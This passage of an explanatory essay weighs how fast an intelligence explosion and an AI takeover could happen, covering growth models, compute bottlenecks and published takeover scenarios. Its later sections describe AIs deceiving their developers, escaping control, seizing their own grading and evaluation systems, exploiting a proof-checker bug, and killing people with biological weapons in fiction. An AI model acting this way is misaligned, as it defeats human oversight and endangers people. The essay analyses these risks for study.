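Three of the four ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimate for language models, the most relevant field, favours an explosion, but the lower end of its range is barely above 1. The last column weakens the extreme claim because, if the first doubling takes a month, the explosion lasts from several months to about two years at these central values, and no value of r could bring it under two months.

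Other groups have interpreted similar data cautiously. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses software returns of about 1.25 and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter derived from them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence for returns above 1 "not conclusive" but recommends that developers prepare for that possibility. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds that returns above 1 are not enough for an intelligence explosion if AI researchers are a poor substitute for the computing power that experiments need.

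### Years of progress in one year

The first doubling could be fast because the computers that train an AI can also run many copies of it. Forethought estimated that the computers used to train a frontier model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would soon reach millions. It guessed that this workforce might cut the doubling time of efficiency from about six months to one or two. But the first AI able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the jump in speed would come later.

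In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden combined this initial jump with r and the distance to the limits of software. They sampled each from a range of values and measured the result in years of AI progress at the recent rate, counting gains from both hardware and software. They thought it about 60% likely that software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and only about 20% likely that it would produce more than ten.

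These odds support large effects within a year of full automation much better than they support effects within weeks. They also depend on the least certain input, the limits of software, which was estimated by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain and having others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, one author conceded that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range used, and that a wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". The 20% may therefore be too low, though how much too low is a guess.

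*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* includes a calculation that assumes no initial jump. It starts from an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and sets λ − β to 0.39. For growth to become ten times as fast, software has to double 8.5 times. Each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, so nine of them take about 17 months. All later doublings together would take less than two more months. The explosion would seem sudden if measured from that point, but it would follow about a year and a half of accelerating progress.

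### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind can last. In 2010 another philosopher, David Chalmers, argued that a machine somewhat more intelligent than its designers could design a successor that improved on it by at least the same proportion. Thorstad answers that evidence for a few such steps is not evidence for many. If each machine were 10% more intelligent than the last, a thousandfold gain would take 73 steps.

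Thorstad's best-known reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. This alone does not count against an explosion, because β already accounts for it and the question is whether λ is larger. Ideas got much harder to find in his example of computer chips, but returns stayed high. The eighteenfold growth in research effort that he cites is just over four doublings. In the roughly four decades after 1971, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. By this measure, r for chips was about 5, far above the threshold. There was no explosion because people did the research, and faster chips did not produce more researchers.

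Thorstad's doubt about long runs still applies despite this reply. If r is 1.2, a thousandfold gain in software requires cumulative research to grow to about 320 times the field's total so far. An estimate from the past decade is weak evidence about whether r will hold up over that much growth. Forethought answers that in some technologies, such as transistors and solar panels, a similar relation between effort and improvement has held for decades and across several orders of magnitude. But Forethought also cites a study of algorithms in general, which found almost no gain in efficiency on large problems in close to half of the classes it examined. Forethought lists the assumption of a stable relation among those that could turn its analysis "on its head" if wrong.

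Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs to it, as performance did in computer chess and weather forecasting. Forethought avoids this issue by counting a software improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as having twice as many AIs would, regardless of test scores. This definition is reasonable for asking whether the loop accelerates. But a thousandfold gain in software, so defined, need not be close to a thousandfold gain in intelligence, and it doesn't directly measure how well the resulting AI could persuade people, design weapons or seize control.

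He adds that one persistent bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources set limits. Both objections are more about computing power and experiments than about the returns to ideas.

Thorstad also asks for strong evidence because the hypothesis is so ambitious. The growth models partly meet this demand. They show that an explosion follows from ordinary assumptions if one ratio, r, is slightly higher than 1, and the measured values are around 1. An explosion in software is therefore a serious possibility. To produce superintelligence in weeks, it would also need a very fast start, and the estimates of r are not evidence for that.

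### A threshold that is not a level of ability

In most versions of the extreme scenario, an AI becomes able enough and the explosion begins. The mathematical scientist Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the threshold is a property of the whole process of research and development, including the people and machines that test and release new models, and that it need not lie at any particular level of ability. He defines a reproduction number:

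R_AI = χa / σ

The gain a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, if people make full use of that AI. The fraction χ (chi) is how much of that gain survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model. The hardness σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. If χ is 1 and the other quantities stay constant, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R_AI equals r.

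Two companies with the same AI can fall on opposite sides of the threshold if their values of χ differ. Suppose that a is 3 and σ is 2. A company that passes on every useful contribution from its AI has an R_AI of 1.5, which is above the threshold. If another company's reviewers and test machines are overloaded and let only half of the gain through, its R_AI is 0.75, which is below the threshold. On Burtsev's account, there is therefore no single answer to the question one of Yudkowsky's readers asked in 2008 about how much intelligence the critical mass would take.

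Crossing the threshold may also go unnoticed at first, because near R_AI = 1 the extra growth is so small that it looks like ordinary progress. Conversely, a laboratory with plenty of money and staff can advance rapidly without crossing it. Burtsev therefore suggests measuring whether increases in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further increases.

Unlike the simple formula, his model also limits the speed of improvement. Hiring more researchers or running more copies makes progress faster, but an improvement cannot help with research until it is part of a working successor. However fast the research runs, a small extra gain can multiply by at most about R_AI in each development cycle. If R_AI is 2 and a cycle lasts six months, the gain doubles every six months. For the gain to grow a thousandfold in three weeks at the same R_AI, each cycle could last only about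 two days.

Burtsev ran several scenarios with a six-month cycle, set so that AGI would arrive in 2050 if AI gave no help. Without help, superintelligence followed AGI after 72 years. With a gain of 3 it took about 12 years, with a gain of 6 it took 2.7 years, and with a gain of 15 about five months. Raising the gain from 6 to 15 brought AGI forward by less than four years but cut the time from AGI to superintelligence to about a sixth. Burtsev chose these gains to produce different kinds of behaviour rather than basing them on measurements, so the scenarios show what the model can do but are not useful as forecasts.

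In all of them, R_AI eventually fell below 1 because progress became too hard. With a gain of 3, it rose only slightly above 1 and fell back below it well before AGI. A takeoff can therefore begin and later stop. A new idea that creates more room for improvement might start another.

Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose that a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.6 at that laboratory and 0.5 at the other. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, since 0.6 is below the threshold of 1, but if both gain 1, each gains 1.1 in the next round, and the gains keep growing. In one of his scenarios, an open network of such laboratories went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories with stronger individual self-improvement loops took 6.1 years.

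Hanson cites leaking innovations as a reason to doubt a sudden local takeoff, but in Burtsev's model leaks can push the whole field past the threshold. The field could then have an intelligence explosion without a single winner. This would still be fast, but it would not give one AI control by default.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Every model so far treats having twice as many AIs as equivalent to having a better one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for research, because in the standard model enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli splits progress into efficiency, which is how much research output AI supplies per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

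If an AI writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because the AI is getting more out of a task it already did. Only new tasks count towards capability. He still assumes that quantity can replace quality within a task, but no longer across research as a whole.

If AIs become more efficient but can't do more kinds of tasks, the work left to humans becomes the bottleneck. If AI can do half of the tasks, research could speed up about sixfold at most, even if the AIs' labour were free and unlimited. This figure uses Tadepalli's central assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for less on another. If AIs learn to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to cover more work, so the AIs' effort is spread thinner. When 100 people work beside AIs that do the work of 900, better coverage can raise output to that of 1,000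 people at most.

The model therefore has two kinds of returns, one for making AI cheaper and one for making it more capable. An explosion needs both to be above 1, so a high value for one cannot make up for the other being below 1.

Tadepalli estimated that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, he had no list of research tasks to check progress against, so he used the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From METR's set of tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. After removing the part of this trend that came from more computing power, he got returns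 of 3.45.

On these figures, AI is becoming able to do new research tasks fast enough for an explosion, but its efficiency may not be improving fast enough. Tadepalli then drew all his inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of the draws, capability passed its threshold in 85%, and both did in 49%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, a result he considers more reliable than the 49%.

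Most of the doubt is about how fast efficiency is improving. One estimate, based on the falling prices of running openly available models, is 3.2-fold a year. A study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations found that most of the historical gain depended on training at larger scale, and that the rest came to only about 9% a year. Dividing by the same growth in staff gives returns of about 1.4 for the first estimate and 0.1 for the second. If the lower figure is right for fixed hardware, there is no software explosion in this model, however capable AI becomes.

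The capability figure assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it, and that METR's software tasks resemble AI research as a whole. If some short tasks are hard to automate, such as judging which of two promising ideas deserves a month of work, the human share would shrink more slowly than the time horizon implies.

The model could underestimate the chance of an explosion for two reasons. First, it assumes that humans always keep some share of the tasks, so it cannot describe what happens after AI takes over the research completely, which is where the Forethought models begin. Second, it treats superhuman judgement about what to study only as a gain in efficiency on one task. An AI that always picked the right experiment might speed up the whole field, and the calculation includes no data from such an AI.

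## Since 2023: how computing power, experiments and data limit the speed

In the growth models, an explosion can finish within weeks only if software first doubles within days. The models assume the length of that first doubling. Whether a few days is realistic depends on what developers do between one AI model and the next, and on how much of that work faster researchers would speed up.

### One round of improvement

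A round of improvement starts when somebody has an idea, writes the code and tries it on small models. If it works, the developer combines it with other ideas in one large training run and tests the result. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, points out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

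The table shows how much this could matter. Apart from the 90 days for the training run, its durations are invented.

| Part of the round | Days now | Days if researchers work 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 15 | 0.15 |
| Code | 45 | 0.45 |
| Experiments on smaller models | 60 | 60 |
| Final training run | 90 | 90 |
| Evaluation (half computer time, half analysis) | 30 | 15 |
| Whole round | 240 | about 166 |

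Researchers who work a hundred times as fast shorten this round by less than a third, because computers do most of what is left.

The 90-day figure comes from a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. In it, a researcher at Epoch AI reported that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. The researcher added that runs had lengthened by around 30% a year over the last decade, and that naively extending this trend would give nine-month runs by 2030. A longer Epoch AI series, starting in 2010, shows growth of about 20% a year. A 90-day run is more than four times as long as a three-week takeoff.

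But developers choose how long to train, and they would choose shorter runs if progress were faster. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible run by taking into account that a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose chips stay the same, software becomes three times as efficient every year, and a run can use only the methods available on its first day. The best length for a run that has to end on a fixed date is then 1/ln 3 years, or about eleven months. If software improved thirty times as fast, the best length would be about eleven days.

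So a training run doesn't always have to take 90 days. However, a shorter run on the same machines does less computing. A two-day run does one forty-fifth as much as a 90-day run, so software has to become 45 times as efficient before the short run can produce even an equally good model. That takes between five and six doublings of efficiency, and the AI has to achieve most of them while its rounds of self-improvement are still long.

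The final run is also only part of the computing cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the earlier expenses: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and unreleased models. A company in a hurry could skip some of this, but it would risk using its one large run on an idea that fails. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers such experiments essential before a long and costly run.

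### A million researchers and a thousand experiments

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computers for 1,000 experiments a week. It replaces the researchers with a million AIs but buys no more computers. Each AI can now run one experiment every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If each AI thinks fifty times as fast as a person, it does nearly a thousand years' worth of human thinking between experiments.

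How much faster the research goes depends on how far thinking can improve or replace experiments. If progress comes only from experimental results, the million AIs are no faster than the thousand people. If nine out of ten experiments people run are uninformative, and careful thought can identify those nine in advance, the same computers produce ten times as many useful results. If thought can replace experiments altogether, the fixed number of computers hardly matters.

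Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If s is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If s is below 1, they are complements, and the pace of research has a ceiling however many researchers join. In the usual formula, if both inputs start with equal weight, that ceiling is 2^(s/(1−s)) times the original pace.

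| Elasticity s | Fastest possible research on fixed compute | Ordinary progress in three weeks at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no speed-up | 3 weeks |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6 weeks |
| 0.83 | about 30 times | 21 months |
| 0.9 | about 500 times | 29 years |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case in the third row, where even an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. But nobody can measure s precisely enough to tell 0.83 from 0.9, and that difference separates less than two years of progress from almost thirty. Someone who wants to rule out a takeoff in weeks therefore has to show that compute is a tight bottleneck, not just that it is a bottleneck.

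### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure this elasticity. They collected figures on staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 data points, each for one company in one year.

Their method assumes that companies want to do research as cheaply as possible. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per researcher, and the size of this response gives s. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If s is 0, the company can't change the mix. If s is 1, it doubles its compute per researcher, and if s is 2.58, it increases it sixfold.

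Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58. Over the period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought much more of it per researcher. If this estimate is right, a million AI researchers could work around the shortage of compute, and an explosion would depend on the returns to software research, r.

Their second estimate uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its raw computing power. As the best models get larger, an experiment close to their size needs more compute, so a company can double its computing power and still be unable to run more of them. Compute became cheaper per operation, but the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay did. This method gives an s of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers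 add nothing without extra experiments. If s is zero, an explosion would require each advance to make the next so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would make explosive progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. The paper relies on one press report, which said that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and applies this ratio to every company in every year. The second estimate calculates the number of experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so the fixed ratio makes that number constant by assumption. The paper acknowledges that the result could be badly wrong. The ratio also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs use only a minority of research and development compute.

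Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. With data from 2020 onwards, the two estimates were 1.49 and −0.77. With DeepMind alone, where the pay data are best, they were 2.30 and almost exactly zero. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell below 1, to 0.89. In the formula above, that would mean a ceiling of roughly 300 times the original pace instead of no ceiling.

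Better data on prices and staff numbers would not settle the question, because the answer also depends on whether AI research needs experiments close to the size of the best models, which is still unknown.

### Ways round the shortage

The most direct reply is that researchers can use smaller experiments. If experiments on a model a thousandth of the full size give reliable results, the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model. It raises the number of experiments, but a fixed reduction in compute per experiment doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Those conditions would change only if the AIs kept getting better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

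Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether advances found on small models carry over to large ones as a key crux of the debate. Experience so far is discouraging. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small tests can also miss ideas that work on larger models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have achieved little, so a laboratory that tested only small models might have rejected the idea.

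AIs could also choose and run experiments better by checking the code for mistakes before a run, stopping failing runs early, and reading every previous result before proposing the next test. Genewein and colleagues expect more capable AI to need fewer experiments because it has better hypotheses. The savings could be large, but nobody has measured how much of today's experimental computing is wasted, so any estimate of the gain, whether tenfold or hundredfold, is a guess.

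A third way to save time is to improve the AI without training a new model. Developers can give an existing model better tools, more time to think or a store of earlier solutions, and every copy can start using them within hours. Genewein and colleagues consider reusable work such as software, proofs and notes a form of self-improvement in itself, comparable to human culture. This is the best candidate for a round of improvement that takes only hours. But they add that the gains from extra thinking time level off fairly quickly in today's models.

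Running more copies is also quick. Research effort on chips took decades to grow eighteenfold, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could multiply its artificial researchers by about twenty within hours by taking computers away from other work. Using computers that serve customers would only reduce the developer's income, but if they came from experiments, the new researchers would have even fewer results to think about.

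### Experiments on the experiments

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that more theory and more statistical analysis of old data will not advance the debate much further. They write that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The models that most people use in this debate do not include this limit.

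They propose three kinds of test. The first would separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. The second would give researchers different compute budgets at random. A shortage of compute would matter a lot if researchers with a tenth of the compute found only a tenth as many improvements, and little if they found nearly as many. The third would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

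Ho and Whitfill consider the case where s is exactly 1. Extra researchers then always help, but the returns to software research, r, shrink by compute's share of the research effort. They put that share at about two thirds, which cuts every estimate of r to about a third of its value. All of their own central estimates then fall below 1, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

According to Epoch AI, Hans Gundlach and colleagues have since carried out part of the third test. They trained an LSTM (an older kind of language model) and a modern transformer at several sizes and compared how much computing each needed for the same result. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computing. A simple extrapolation to 10^23 operations suggests it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

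Most of that gain came from only two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Much of the apparently steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from training a few good designs on more and more computers. An AI limited to fixed hardware could not make progress that way.

But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or the training that follows the main run. The essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year. It also lists the strength of compute bottlenecks among the open problems. Giving researchers random budgets seems the most useful of the three ideas, because it tests the disputed quantity directly and doesn't need a frontier-sized run for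 every participant.

### Skills that are slow to practise

According to the same essay, better data may account for most of the recent software progress, and it could allow improvement without larger runs. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training compute. But this method requires an existing model to imitate, so it reduces the compute needed for a given ability without improving the best AI.

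To go further, an AI needs data that people have not already written down. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. AI can produce its own training data, but training repeatedly on unfiltered output has made models worse. Such data works when there is a way to separate good answers from bad ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play each game quickly.

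Mathematics is also well suited to this, since a program can check a formal proof line by line. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI produced in 2026, many in a form that a computer can verify. Much of AI research is similar, because a training run produces a score. An AI could therefore improve much faster at mathematics and AI research than at other things.

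Other skills give slow or doubtful feedback. Suppose an AI wants to learn how to win over a hostile government, and each attempt takes three months to succeed or fail. It cannot finish even one attempt in three weeks, and making many attempts at once would not bring the first results any sooner, as with the protein orders in Yudkowsky's scenario. Simulations help where they are accurate, but in much of biology and politics they are not. Genewein and colleagues add that chemical reactions and heavy machinery run at their own speeds, however fast the AI thinks.

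They also discuss a more controversial limit, the "abstraction barrier". They think a modern language model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to work its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If AI has to discover concepts of that depth by testing them against the physical world, its intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science. They present this as a hypothesis, and allow that large groups of AIs could still far outperform people without any such discovery. The barrier would matter less for writing better training software than for inventing new weapons, so it may lengthen takeover time more than improvement time.

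Fast improvement also needs a reliable way to measure improvement. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick, though some objected. An AI that trains its successors against a faulty test could quickly produce many generations that are better only at passing the test. The harder it optimises for the test score, the more likely it is to find such faults. No one yet knows how to test general ability far above the human level.

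### Byrnes and the brain-like alternative

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way the brain does, argued in 2025 that most of these limits apply to language models and not to AI in general. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex, that needs far less compute and data.

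His main evidence is that the human brain already runs such an algorithm. The cortex consists of many similar units, and the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome. Like Yudkowsky, he points to how little evolution had to change to turn an ape's brain into a human one. He also notes that children who hear no grammatical language can invent one together, so they can't simply be imitating what they have heard.

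Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. Training it to adult level might take a couple of weeks. He thinks superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of further research once the approach was clearly relevant to general intelligence. He estimates that the approach would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and he doesn't rule out this happening in a single training run.

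This is one of the few recent arguments that can produce the extreme timetable, and it doesn't need recursive self-improvement. Also, if one card is enough to run one human-level mind, the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of them as soon as the new AI was built.

Many readers objected, and some used Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version should come first. Byrnes replied that an AI which doesn't begin by imitating human text has to do most of its learning before it can compete with language models, so its early versions would earn little money or attention. He added that anyone who expects gradual progress must name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but then hold it back for years, and he could not see one. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is weaker because people often discover such obstacles only when they run into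 them.

The claim about the graphics card is doubtful. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of a powerful gaming card. Nobody knows how many bytes a connection is worth, so this does not refute Byrnes, but his estimate holds only if the brain is extremely wasteful. Another reader said that several quite different designs for language models perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that the gains come mostly from scale. A third replied that those designs might all share the same flaw.

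Byrnes also believed that language models would not get beyond what humans already know. The new mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list count against this, at least in fields where a computer can check the work. Byrnes chose not to argue for his view that language models cannot reach superintelligence. If he is wrong, they may reach it before anyone finds the new algorithm.

The data limit also applies to Byrnes's two-week training time. A person takes about twenty years to become an adult, so an AI that did the same in two weeks would have to take in experience more than 500 times as fast. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. But AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed inside a computer. A brain-like AI could read and run simulations at high speed, and many copies could learn in parallel and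 pool what they learned. But when it had to act in the world to learn something, it would have to wait as long as a person would to see the result.

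## Since 2024: scenarios of how a superintelligence would take control

The growth models stop once AI is far more capable than people. What happens next depends on the AI's goals, what it has access to and how governments react. Nobody has data from which to extrapolate these, so writers have turned to stories. A story is weak evidence that its ending will happen, because each added step could go differently. But writing one means committing to an order of events, and often to a timetable, which general arguments about superior intelligence rarely require.

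Even people who set out to write such a timetable find it hard. Daniel Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had meant to continue an earlier scenario, which ends in 2026, through AGI and superintelligence. He deleted the last chapter because, when he reached 2027, the automation of research was taking off in the scenario and too much had become uncertain.

### From automated research to a military lead

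Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Its chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* starts with AI that can do the whole job of an expert AI researcher. He estimated that a developer's computers could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and that these would soon work at ten times human speed and later at a hundred times. Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient every year, a rate that multiplies efficiency by roughly 100,000 over ten years. Aschenbrenner thought the AIs could probably achieve the same gain in under a year.

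He did not expect a million times as much research effort to bring progress a million times as fast, because the AIs would share a limited supply of compute for experiments. He considered this the most important bottleneck and concluded that the explosion would not happen overnight. He settled on a tenfold speedup because he judged that such able researchers would use the same compute at least ten times as well. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments should cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. These estimates are informed opinions rather than measurements. He also allowed that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, which could delay the explosion by a couple of years.

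After that, superintelligence would solve robotics and make large advances across science within years, and an industrial explosion would follow. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought this could happen even before robots were ready, because a superintelligence could break into military computers and persuade generals and voters. Much of *Situational Awareness* is about which government would hold this advantage, but an AI that had escaped everyone's control would have it too.

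In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AIs no cleverer than humans could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. A response to his essay, *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers who appear within about a year, or that so many would be useful outside certain sectors. AI research is probably one of those sectors, since nearly all the work happens on computers. The objection is therefore stronger against a rapid transformation of everything else than against rapid progress in AI research.

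### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives much more exact dates. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research during 2027. The speed-up factor compares the company's pace of progress with that of human researchers working without AI.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outdoes the best human programmers in AI research | March 2027 | 5 |
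| AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 |
| AI vastly better than any human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 |
| AI much better than the best humans at every kind of intellectual work | December 2027 | 2,000 |

Improvement takes about nine months counting from the programmer, or four counting from the researcher. The last step takes roughly a month, but at 250 times the human pace, that is equivalent to about 21 years of human research. Someone who began paying attention in November would think superintelligence had arrived within weeks.

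The last two factors are possible only if compute limits research fairly weakly. In the usual formula for research on fixed compute, a speed-up of 250 requires an elasticity, s, of at least 0.89, and a speed-up of 2,000 requires about 0.92. If s were 0.83, the speed-up could not exceed about 30, and progress in the scenario would stall near its August milestone.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the darker one, the company finds signs that its AI has been deceiving it, but carries on because it fears that China will catch up. The AI designs a superintelligent successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. At first, the successor gives excellent advice, wins the trust of officials and uses the arms race with China to justify building enormous numbers of robots and weapons. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company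 stops when it finds the evidence, returns to AIs whose reasoning it can read, and keeps control.

In *AI 2027*, the physical takeover comes about two and a half years after superintelligence. Takeover time is probably shorter, because humans lose any realistic chance of reversing the AI's control well before 2030. But the superintelligence needs to win trust and have robots built before it can do without people, and each takes longer than three weeks.

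### A takeover that starts before superintelligence

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a different story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Their AI, called Sable, is not a superintelligence when it escapes from its developer's control. It copies itself onto other computers, gets money and works through people, many of whom do not know what they are helping. It then secretly causes a pandemic. The survivors need AI to look for treatments and to do the work of the dead and the sick, so they give it more computers and robots. Sable becomes superintelligent only late in the story, and humanity's end comes quickly after that.

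Takeover time is close to zero here, or even negative, because Sable gains most of its power before it becomes superintelligent. The whole takeover still takes many months at the very least, because a pandemic has to spread and people have to build robots and put them to work. In the 2008 scenario, superintelligence came first and then gained physical power through nanotechnology. The book reverses much of that order, so its plot does not need a newly built superintelligence to conquer the world from a few servers.

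Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would follow this path. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. This is a fair reason for not knowing how an AI would take control, but it doesn't show how quickly that would happen, because you can predict the winner of a game without knowing how long it will last. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas an AI on a few servers would start with almost no resources, and critics dispute how large a disadvantage superior skill can overcome.

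In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien reviewed the book's first year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They mention that by March Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and that AI agents manipulated people in a later incident. These events make Sable's first moves more believable, but they are much weaker evidence for the later ones, in which the AI has to keep its gains while whole countries are looking for it.

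### Christiano's snowball

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the standard case for gradual change, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned of a high risk of takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AIs with their own goals run the world as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military.

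Christiano's scenario starts with AI that automates AI research. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

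The conflict begins with cheating. Developers train AIs by rewarding high scores, so the AIs learn to pursue high scores, sometimes by deceiving whoever does the grading. For a very capable AI, the surest way to a perfect score may be to control the grading itself, and then the company that could take that control away. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on the lectures, describes the AI then spreading across the internet, taking over other organisations and recruiting human allies, gaining strength as it goes. Christiano compares this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. Those agents did not, however, treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely.

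The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that many people will not believe that such an incident could escalate. He says it might stop if the AI collected its reward and wanted nothing more, if it decided that going further was too risky, or if people noticed in time. He still finds escalation plausible, because an AI that has taken control of its own grading has a reason to disable anyone who might take that control back. That motive explains why the AI might try to control one company. It would extend to governments only if the AI expected them to intervene and thought it could win, so the AI would need to be very capable already for the escalation to get far.

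Mowshowitz remarks that, except for the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. But the timing matters a good deal. If superintelligence arrived as early as 2027 and the economy soon doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own 2018 output test, because output is nowhere near doubling in the preceding four years.

### How long the four scenarios take

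| Scenario | AI at the start | Improvement time | Route to power | Takeover time | What people fail to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Does the work of expert AI researchers | Perhaps under a year | Technological and military lead, then robots and industry | Advances in robotics and science take years | Halt the automated research |
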